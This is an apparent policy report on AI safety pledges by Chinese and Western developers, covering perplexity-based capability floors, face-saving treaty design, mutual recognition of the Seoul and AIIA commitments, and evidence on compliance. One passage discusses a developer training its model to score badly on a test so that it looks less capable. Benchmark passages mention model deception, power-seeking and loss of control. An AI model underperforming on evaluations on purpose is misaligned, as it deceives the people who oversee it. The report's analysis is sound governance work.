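perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below the limit without safeguards.

Such a limit is worded the same for every developer, but at first it restricts only the leader. Suppose the floor is 5.0, the leading developer is at 5.1, a follower is at 5.6, and both scores fall by 0.1 a month. The leader reaches the floor after one month and the follower after six, a lead of five months. If the leader then needs eight months to prove that its safeguards are adequate, the follower catches up during that time.

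But the gap widens if safeguards are easier for the leader. Suppose the leader needs only two months and meets the floor in month three. The follower arrives in month six, needs four months because it has fewer chips and a smaller safety team, and meets the floor in month ten. The gap has grown from five months to seven. An open-weight developer might wait much longer, because it would have to show that its safeguards still worked after other people had modified the model.

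A Chinese developer that is some months behind could therefore sign now with almost no immediate effect on its work, and might even welcome a rule that slowed OpenAI. Its reasons to keep the promise would weaken as it approached the floor. An American developer should expect this and ask for verification before slowing down, rather than waiting until the Chinese developer reaches the floor.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. That method could make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its prediction of ordinary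 text. A follower could then become dangerous while still some way from the floor, and the leader could violate the spirit of the limit without crossing the floor.

Under this rule, a developer near the floor would want its model to look less capable, whereas companies usually want high benchmark scores. It could train the model to predict the test text badly, so the organisers would have to keep the text secret. They would also need a fair mix of languages, since a model trained mainly on Chinese might look less capable than it was if the text were all in English.

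Open weights would help because anyone who has them can calculate the model's perplexity. For a closed model, the developer has to provide the probabilities or let an auditor measure them. Moonshot and DeepSeek could take up Kaplan's offer by measuring their released models on the same text as Anthropic, without committing to stop at any particular perplexity. The results would show how far each company was from a proposed floor, and therefore how much it would give up by agreeing to one.

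## Face-saving ways to design a commitment

Moonshot or DeepSeek might be willing to measure its models on the same text as Anthropic but still not want its name on an American proposal. Equal duties don't remove that reluctance, because the company is worried about how signing would look. Organisers can sometimes overcome it with a face-saving design, which arranges the wording, order and authorship of a commitment so that a company can accept it without appearing to submit to a rival.

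Such a design lowers R, the political risk, in the earlier condition for signing, B > C + R + L. It doesn't reduce the cost of the tests or the danger that rivals will cheat, so a developer that stayed out of the Seoul Commitments because of the red lines would also turn down a more tactful version.

### Face as standing before an audience

The sociologist Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through his behaviour towards others. People lose face when something becomes known that doesn't fit the image they have presented, and save it by keeping up the impression that they haven't lost it. Goffman took the expression "to give face" from Chinese usage, where it means to arrange for someone else to make a better showing than he otherwise could. An organiser gives face, for example, by letting a Chinese body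 announce a pledge first.

Goffman was describing people in conversation. A company's face is its standing with audiences that can reward or punish it, and a Chinese developer has at least three such audiences. If Alibaba signed the Seoul Commitments, the signature might reassure a bank in Jakarta that was considering its cloud services. An official at China's industry ministry might ask why Alibaba had made promises to the British, and people on Chinese social media might complain that foreigners were setting rules for a Chinese company.

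An organiser needs to know which audience the company is worried about, because the remedies differ. Officials can be briefed privately beforehand, but the public will see only the headline, and foreign customers will want a clear English text.

### Experiments on face in bargaining

Psychologists have tested how much people will give up to avoid looking weak. Johnson's *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* describes a 1968 experiment by Bert Brown in which a scripted accomplice exploited participants in a bargaining game. An audience then told some participants they looked foolish and weak, and told others they looked good. The humiliated participants retaliated more often and more severely, even though retaliating reduced their winnings.

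In a later series, Brown offered people a large payment for performing an embarrassing task and describing their feelings to a panel, or a small payment for describing their feelings anonymously in writing. *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position* (Druckman and Rozelle, 1975) reports that participants gave up more money to avoid the panel when its members were there to judge them.

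Johnson ran his own test with 20 male students in Buffalo, New York. Each raced an opponent across a map towards goals worth different numbers of points. The opponent, secretly an accomplice, threatened to fine the student 3,000 points for going to the best goal, which was worth 3,000. The second-best goal was worth 1,000, so anyone who believed the threat would expect to score more by giving way. When a man recorded the moves, nine of ten students gave way at once, but when an attractive woman recorded them, only two of ten did, and four never gave way.

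In their questionnaires, the students watched by the woman rated their opponent as less greedy and more foolish than the other students did. Johnson concluded that they had taken the threat as a personal attack rather than a bid for points. The sample was tiny, and the students may have wanted to impress the woman by winning. Still, the danger for an organiser is clear, because a British minister who announced that Chinese companies had finally accepted British rules could make the next company refuse terms it would otherwise have taken.

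An audience can make people more willing to shift their position. Druckman and Rozelle asked 196 students in Houston to argue against their own religious views in a debate. Students who expected someone to watch and judge them moved further towards the opposite view, scoring 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.49 for those who expected to debate in private. They apparently wanted to look like good debaters. A developer whose customers admire careful testing may likewise sign a safety pledge because people are watching, whatever its managers believe.

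The evidence on neutral hosts is mixed. *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (Pruitt and Johnson, 1970) reports an experiment with 96 students in which negotiators made substantial concessions when a mediator suggested a settlement halfway between their positions. The mediator's involvement also made them feel less weak for conceding. But *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior* (Johnson and Tullar, 1972) found that bargainers with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no third party. One possible reason is that a third party adds an audience. A host such as Singapore might therefore do best to let the two sides bargain alone and offer a compromise only if they get stuck.

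The first approach to a company should be private too. *The role of face in the decision not to negotiate* (2010) treats the threat to face as a social risk that can keep people from negotiating, even when they would gain money by it. A developer can consider a confidential invitation without risking press reports of a refusal.

### Whether concern for face is Chinese

The students in Buffalo and Houston are good reason not to treat concern for face as peculiarly Chinese. In *Face and Stereotyped Notions About Chinese Face Behavior*, Ho (1980) traced the stereotype to early writers such as the American missionary Arthur Smith, who published his account of Chinese characteristics in 1894. After reviewing Chinese and Western work, Ho concluded that Chinese people are more conscious than others of the role of face in social life, partly because their language has so many expressions for it.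 He thought it more useful to study how such behaviour varies between settings than to rank peoples by how much they care about face.

Ho also complained that appeals to face often explain nothing, like saying that a schoolboy skips his homework because he is lazy. Attributing Tencent's absence from a list to face only relabels the absence until someone identifies which audience Tencent was worried about and what it stood to lose.

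### Techniques and the concessions they hide

The most familiar technique is to issue a domestic text first. A company signs a Chinese pledge and can then present a foreign signature as an extension of it, which hides how much of the content came from abroad. Singer sees Beijing doing this in its AI diplomacy, wording the domestic project in "Party-speak". The technique fails if companies sign only the domestic text, as 14 of the 17 original AIIA signatories have.

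A commitment relabeled as domestic policy can also keep its subject but lose the obligation to act on it. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework to help carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the framework listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrollable AI among the risks, but that few of its technical measures addressed them.

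Two hosts could instead release parallel texts at the same hour, one in Beijing and one in London. Neither would appear to have followed the other, although each had made its text depend on the other's. But if one host postponed its release on the day, the other would appear to have conceded alone. Translation could also introduce differences between the texts, as it already has between the Chinese and English versions of CnAISDA's documents.

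With mutual recognition, both pledges stay as they are. Each host declares that a company that has carried out certain duties under the other pledge has also met the corresponding duties under the host's own. This means each host accepts a rival's judgement of what is good enough. Officials eager for a success may declare a weak duty equal to a strong one.

Joint drafting makes it hard to tell who gave way, because every clause has several authors, though a leaked early draft would show which side lost each argument. Joint drafting is also slow, and a participant can weaken a text and then decline to sign it.

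Co-hosting hides the fact that one party has come to the other's meeting. It only works if the co-host controls part of the agenda, since companies will notice if its role is purely symbolic. The co-host also has to be a country whose presence changes how the event looks in Beijing. Britain's co-hosting with South Korea probably did little to change that, because South Korea is an American ally.

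Rotating chairs, as in APEC, let a government accept a rival's lead this year because its own turn is coming. But a new chair usually wants a new text to announce, so companies may find that nobody asks about last year's promises.

The least demanding option is to endorse principles without joining a scheme. A developer might say that it supports the aims of the Seoul Commitments, or that its own rules are consistent with them. It would then be conceding that a foreign text sets a sensible standard, without specifying which duties it accepts. The organiser could ask it to list those duties in a published company policy that doesn't mention Seoul.

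### What governments did in 2023 and 2024

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Two weeks later China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. China already had its own AI governance text, so supporting a British one looked less like following Britain's lead.

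This sequence fits the domestic-first technique, but it has other explanations. The forum was an obvious place to launch any Chinese initiative, and Beijing may have wanted a rival offer for developing countries. Having a Chinese text was also not enough to get China to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul six months later.

The two governments backed each other more directly at the United Nations in 2024. On 21 March the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States.

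China and the United States each added their names late to the other's UN resolution on AI. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined the American text at the last minute. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the Chinese draft of 25 June, which doesn't list the United States as a sponsor, so the United States must have joined in the final week. The American text also involved some joint drafting. PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts* reports that American officials spent several months negotiating it with more than 120 countries, including China.

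China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role. In the same press briefing, he attacked a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips. Evidently, the two sides could exchange courtesies over the resolutions without pretending that relations were good.

It also required little of either country. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in an American law journal, points out that the American resolution created no rules and proposed no form of international governance. Bloomberg calls the Chinese resolution largely symbolic. The goodwill did not last; Washington has opposed the UN's work on AI governance since 2025.

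These cases show that the two governments will endorse each other's texts when little is at stake. They are much weaker evidence about companies, none of which signed anything. Two developers could likewise endorse each other's safety frameworks, but keeping that commitment could mean withdrawing a product, which co-sponsoring a resolution does not require of a government.

The resolutions could still help a company justify its signature. The American one encourages measures to prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems before deployment. If a pledge on testing quoted that passage, a Chinese developer could tell officials that China had co-sponsored the wording.

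Governments may also agree to commitments because others are watching. In ChinaTalk, Gewirtz recalls that Beijing warmed to AI safety talks partly because it realised that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership. An organiser could offer a Chinese developer similar recognition by inviting it as one of the few companies whose models matter most, rather than asking it to join late a commitment that others had drawn up.

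### Mutual recognition between the Seoul and AIIA Commitments

Of all these techniques, mutual recognition would make the most use of signatures that already exist. China has an official phrase to support it. AI Safety in China reports that the capacity-building plan China announced at the UN in September 2024 backed "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks" and joint risk assessments. An arrangement could work in five steps:

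1. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAICT agree on a list, in Chinese and English, of the duties in both pledges.
2. They decide what evidence a company must publish for each duty. For red-teaming, this could be a report naming the risks, the date of the tests and who carried them out.
3. A small panel certifies which duties are equivalent.
4. The hosts of the two pledges publish the result on the same day, each in its own name.
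5. Each company files one report a year, which counts under both pledges.

Neither CAICT nor the British institute should certify equivalence alone, because each belongs to one of the two camps. Each could nominate one member of a three-person panel, and the two could agree on a chair from a third country. A suitable Chinese nominee might come from the new working group on technical standards for AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The panel should decide unanimously, because under majority voting a member could be publicly outvoted, whereas a failure to agree would only leave one duty off the list.

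The reports would have to leave some things out. Sheehan warns in ChinaTalk that learning how to test a model for a dangerous capability may indirectly help someone build that capability, though he thinks the two sides could share fairly high-level information about their methods. A company could report that it had tested whether its model would help with pathogens without publishing the test questions.

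The panel would certify individual duties, never a whole pledge, because some duties appear in only one text.

| Duty | Where it appears | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Both | Recognise |
| Disclosure of capabilities and limits | Both | Recognise |
| Red-teaming before release | Both, but only Seoul's names severe threats | Recognise if the report covers severe threats |
| Thresholds and a promise to stop | Seoul only | AIIA signatories add a supplement |
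| Safeguards for open-source models; protection against poisoned data | AIIA only | Seoul signatories add a supplement |

A supplement is a short promise that a company makes in its own name. For example, Alibaba could promise not to publish the weights of any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, basing the wording on CAICT's advice about cancelling a deployment. Meta could add a promise about the safety of its open models. Because both sides would be adding something, neither would appear to be the only one catching up.

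Some AIIA signatories would refuse to promise to hold back a model. The hosts should list the duties each company has accepted and leave that one blank if the company has refused it. A label such as "partly compliant" would embarrass the company for no benefit, but recognising its pledge as a whole would be worse, because the company would get the same credit as one that had made the promise.

### Ambiguity and evasion

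One objection is that if a text is vague enough for everyone to sign, everyone can also ignore it. Goffman gives this some support. He thought people in conversation usually give each other's claims a "working" acceptance, offering temporary lip service to judgements they don't share. That is enough for a conversation, but a pledge on biological weapons has to hold after the meeting ends.

Vagueness about who led, who followed and whose idea it was is fairly harmless. Britain and China can disagree forever about whether the AIIA Commitments derive from the Seoul text without affecting any test. But if the text is vague about which models a company must test, or what it must do after a bad result, the company can do as it likes. The terms "realistic" baselines and "appropriate" measures give companies that freedom.

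Some companies may sign only if the duty itself is vague. Organisers could accept this for a limited time, with a clause that lapses unless the parties agree on a test and a threshold within a year. The lapse would at least be public, and no company could keep taking credit for an empty promise.

A precise duty also gives companies concerned about face a reason to keep their safety commitments. Ho discusses the anthropologist Hsien-chin Hu's 1944 distinction between two Chinese ideas of face: *mien-tzu*, the prestige that comes from success, and *lien*, society's confidence in a person's moral character. Signing a rival's text may reduce a company's prestige, but breaking its own public promise damages confidence in its character, which Hu considered the more serious loss. The company runs that risk only if the promise is precise enough for outsiders to tell that it was broken.

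The host still has to raise a suspected breach without provoking the defiance Brown and Johnson observed. Johnson advised delivering threats in private, because confronting people in public makes them harder to influence. If a company didn't submit its annual report, the host could write to the company confidentially and allow 30 days for a reply before publishing its name. The company could then correct an oversight quietly, and the deadline would prevent it from hiding a broken promise.

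## Whether promises made in Chinese-led forums are kept

No host yet collects annual reports from the companies that signed its pledge, so evidence on whether Chinese developers keep their safety promises comes from company documents, outside tests and the news. Some promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Evidence that a company kept it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul only) | A public document with thresholds | Anyone |
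| Hold back a model that is too risky (Seoul only) | A delayed, restricted or cancelled release | Staff, and outsiders if the company explains the decision |
| Set up a safety team | A named head and staff | Staff, and outsiders in part |
| Test models before release | A dated report on methods and results | Staff; outsiders can test the model only once they have access |
| Protect data and infrastructure | An audit or penetration test | The company and its auditor or regulator |
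| Disclose capabilities and limits | A technical report or model card | Anyone |
| Do safety research | Published papers | Anyone |

Broken promises are easier to see under the Seoul Commitments than under the AIIA Commitments. Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, so outsiders can tell when one hasn't. A company that promised to run a test may still have run it even if it publishes nothing. An AIIA signatory without a safety framework has broken no promise, because the AIIA never asked for one.

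### The Seoul signatories

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese companies on the Seoul list had fulfilled its commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed Zhipu's safety framework as published and said the company was putting it into practice. The next edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the framework as not published. Companies rarely unpublish a safety framework, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake. The original signatories had promised their frameworks by February 2025, so Zhipu's was 16 months late when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

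Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has been more willing to sign statements. In October 2025 he endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No other leader of the nine companies in the index did so.

The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so the judgement in AI Frontiers seems to be the most recent one on them.

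The index covers six other Seoul signatories, all of them Western. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published frameworks, which is the promise that is easiest to check. The French company Mistral and the one Chinese signatory in the index have not.

The Western companies did worse on the harder promise, which was to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some of them made the pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider it under certain conditions. The Seoul text lets companies write their own thresholds, so a company can loosen its framework without clearly breaking the commitment. This makes a promise to stop much weaker, because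 the company can rewrite it as a model approaches the red line.

A Chinese developer asked to accept a red line today can point out that the American signatories are backing away from theirs.

### What the AIIA signatories disclosed

According to the reader's reply disputing the AI Frontiers article, DeepSeek and other large AIIA signatories disclosed how they had carried out the commitments in July 2025, after CAICT asked for details of their safety work. CAICT's account of WAIC 2025, published with the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), supports this in general terms. It describes efforts at the conference to promote what leading companies had done under their voluntary commitments, and reports that foreign colleagues praised them highly.

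These disclosures were the companies' own descriptions of their work. CAICT described "test verification" (测试验证) as a next step, which suggests that nobody had verified them by then. Such disclosures are still useful, because once a company names a safety team, outsiders can ask about it later.

Self-reporting is a weak check in any country. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. By summer 2026 xAI had stopped answering the survey, the institute had downgraded the framework's status to "in progress", and its reviewers had found the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

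CAICT could do better, because it tests models itself. Its first safety benchmark, in 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but the results it published later were narrower. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. All 15 models in one set of results hallucinated more than 10% of the time. These results are useful to a bank choosing a chatbot, but they do not help anyone judge whether a developer has controlled a severe risk.

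Later that year CAICT tested models that write code and, according to Concordia AI, found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In February 2026 it released a second version of the benchmark, which also covers deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects.

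CAICT has historically published its results without naming the companies. Readers can learn that most coding models have weak safeguards but not whether DeepSeek's or Alibaba's are among them, so a signatory with bad results avoids public embarrassment. Participation also appears to be voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for companies to register, so a company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away.

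CAICT could fix most of this without new powers by publishing each signatory's results by name, with the company's reply, and listing the signatories that declined the test. Some companies might then leave the AIIA Commitments, but that would at least be informative.

The AIIA's agent commitments of February 2026 have no comparable record yet. The alliance has been collecting examples of good practice from cloud companies that host the OpenClaw agent and testing their security, but it hasn't publicly matched the results to the 13 signatories.

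### Chinese and Western companies on the same measure

The *AI Safety Index* is the most useful comparison because it applies the same 37 indicators to nine companies. The Future of Life Institute gathered public documents, news reports, benchmark results and survey answers. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi in Beijing and Stuart Russell in California, graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

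| Company | Pledges signed | Published safety framework | Grade for risk assessment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Seoul | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | Yes | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | Seoul | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | Seoul and AIIA | No | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | AIIA | No | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | Seoul | Yes | D− | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | AIIA | No | F | 0.47 |
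| Mistral | Seoul | No | F | 0.33 |

Three companies failed overall: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the six Western ones 1.54. But safety records differ more among the Western companies, whose scores run from 0.33 to 2.66, a range nearly three times as wide as the gap between the two averages.

Zhipu accepted the stricter Seoul text and Alibaba only the AIIA's, but their scores differ by just 0.01. If a British-hosted pledge with stricter terms had changed Zhipu's conduct much, its score should have exceeded Alibaba's by more, though two companies are too few to settle whether the host matters.

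The scores do not measure compliance directly. Reviewers gave the companies without a safety framework a little credit just for signing safety commitments, so it is slightly circular to use the index as evidence that signing leads to safer conduct. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic.

The index also depends heavily on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and Chinese developers send much of their safety paperwork to regulators, not the public. The institute tried to correct for this by briefing reviewers on Chinese law. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company that received an F for risk assessment may therefore have run tests without publishing the results. Even so, the AIIA signatories promised to be open about their models' limits and risks, and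 companies that publish almost nothing on dangerous capabilities are not keeping that promise well.

The evidence on safety teams is better. Reviewers raised the grades of Zhipu and Alibaba slightly because both have dedicated safety teams, as the AIIA Commitments require. They also found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. These promises demand less of a company than withholding a model, and companies appear to have kept them more often.

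Concordia AI's figures are consistent with this. It found that three of 13 Chinese developers (23%) gave details of their safety assessments in 2025. Like the index, this count measures disclosure, so the other ten may have tested their models without publishing details.

The evidence on the research promise is more encouraging. Concordia AI collected Chinese papers on frontier safety and found growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse, whereas earlier evaluations had concentrated on offensive content. It found less work on interpreting the internal workings of frontier models. Progress on this promise is the hardest to attribute to a particular company, though, because the collection also includes work by universities and state laboratories.

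Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests models. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026). By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. This does not prove that anyone broke a promise, because a developer can follow all its procedures and still produce a riskier model if the model is more capable. Some of the increase may also come from changes in the tests, since Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July. But the indices should not be climbing this fast if the pledges were keeping risk down overall.

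### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu worked with vetted security partners during the delay and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

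This looks closer to the Seoul procedure than anything else a Chinese signatory has done publicly. A developer found a dangerous capability, disclosed it and postponed the release while outsiders ran tests. Zhipu had promised pre-release testing in both Seoul and Beijing.

However, without a safety framework, nobody outside Zhipu knows what result would have made it keep the weights private. The two-week delay gave defenders some useful time to prepare, but people who wanted the model for attacks could get it afterwards, and Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over the weights once they were public. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

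The pledges may have had some influence, though they had been in force for more than 18 months by then. A commercial motive is at least as plausible, because announcing that a model is almost too good at hacking to release also advertises it, and security companies are potential customers. Regulation is a weaker explanation for this case, because China did not propose export controls on AI hacking tools until October.

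### Kimi and the removal of hacking data

Unlike Zhipu, Moonshot changed the model and not just the release date. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports.

InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises Reuters reporting, says that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and from the environments in which it learned by trial and error. Moonshot then tested internally how well models could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. The filtered model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the filtered model failed twice as often but still succeeded four times in five. It also remained better at hacking than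 Moonshot's previous model.

Filtering training data suits open-weight models because restoring knowledge a model never acquired takes more work than training away its refusals. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. This is close to a red line, but one that moves as other open models improve, since it allows Moonshot to match their cyber capabilities.

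Moonshot announced the most technically demanding precaution of any Chinese developer in 2026. A safety pledge was probably not the reason, because Moonshot does not appear on any published list of signatories.

Regulation could explain more of it. About a week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Moonshot must have started filtering its data before that, since it still had to train the model, but it may have known the proposal was coming. It also had a commercial reason to be careful, because its previous release had alarmed American policymakers and a reputation for helping hackers could hurt its sales to companies abroad.

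### ByteDance's safety departments

In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly formed a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin, its Chinese video business (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). In October, ByteDance's research team, Seed, announced a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness.

ByteDance's Seed would be the first frontier laboratory in China with a department for large-model safety and alignment, according to a Chinese news report cited in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). The department's head reports directly to the head of Seed. *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (吕, 2026) reports that the department takes in the existing Responsible AI team and part of the chat team. It will work on the safety of agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear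 risks. ByteDance was also recruiting ten researchers worldwide, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026).

ByteDance had promised specialised safety teams when its cloud business signed the AIIA Commitments 22 months earlier. It had a Responsible AI team before the change, so it may already have been keeping that promise. The AIIA text does not mention biological or nuclear weapons, so ByteDance did not need to include them in the new department's remit to meet its commitments.

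The News International links ByteDance's hiring to closer government attention to AI agents in both China and the United States. ByteDance also has a commercial reason, because it sells agents and customers will be reluctant to give them access to company systems if they misbehave. Ten researchers is a small number for a company of its size, but it is harder to quietly abandon a permanent department than a written pledge.

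### Pledges, regulation and commercial interest

These changes probably had a common cause other than the pledges. If the pledges had caused them, companies that signed more pledges should have changed sooner or more than the others. Zhipu had signed in both places, ByteDance only in China and Moonshot apparently in neither, yet all three acted within about ten weeks of one another. The common cause may be that by the summer of 2026 their models were becoming useful for real attacks, and both governments had noticed.

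Regulation has changed company conduct more visibly than the pledges have. During 2026 the CAC ran a campaign against abuses of AI, including unregistered models and poisoned training data. In the first stage, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other products, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. No AIIA signatory is known to have been penalized for breaking its commitments.

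The digest also lists what individual companies did in response. DeepSeek added software that detects anomalies when it collects and prepares data. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, Zhipu built a model to review text and images, and MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses or phishing software.

DeepSeek's new software shows how hard it is to attribute a safety measure to a pledge. The AIIA Commitments include guarding against data poisoning, so an annual report could fairly list the software as a promise kept. But DeepSeek introduced it, or at least publicised it, during a campaign by a regulator that can take products off the market. The pledge may have led engineers to think about the problem earlier, but nothing in the public record shows that it did.

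A better test would use a commitment that Chinese law does not also require and that brings the company no obvious business, such as publishing a safety framework with red lines. Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory for which there is evidence from 2026, had not published one.

### Safety as a compliance obligation

This fits what Graylin heard at WAIC 2026, that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as a compliance obligation. His contacts paid comparatively little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and Graylin and colleagues report that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index*, working from documents, similarly thought the ratings of Zhipu and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation, not the companies' own initiative. One reviewer called complete deference to the government on extreme risks "complete passivity".

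A company that follows a good rule because it has to is safer than one that agrees with the rule but ignores it. But Chinese rules have mostly concerned content, so a company can comply fully without testing for severe risks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best counterexample. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for identifying, monitoring and reducing severe risks. The framework sets red lines for intolerable risk and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. They also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against it and published the results. Some models crossed a yellow line, but none crossed a red one. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used evaluation software written by Britain's AI Security Institute.

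No pledge or regulation required this. Triolo writes in the collection by Graylin and colleagues that the laboratory now treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. At WAIC 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, described a single process for testing a model's abilities, safety, behaviour as an agent and use of tools. Chinese researchers can therefore write thresholds and test against them at a Chinese institution without upsetting officials in Beijing.

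The laboratory is state-backed, however, and doesn't depend on selling models as Moonshot and Zhipu do. Its framework shows that Chinese companies could produce one, but not that they are about to. It has also published thresholds for a field in which it both develops models and judges them, so rivals may be reluctant to give it access to unreleased models.

The laboratory doesn't need permission from AIIA signatories to test their open-weight models. It could test each new release, name the company, and publish the results beside whatever the company had disclosed about the same risks. This would cover only released models, but it would be the first regular check on the AIIA Commitments done by someone other than the signatories, with results that outsiders could trace to a particular company.
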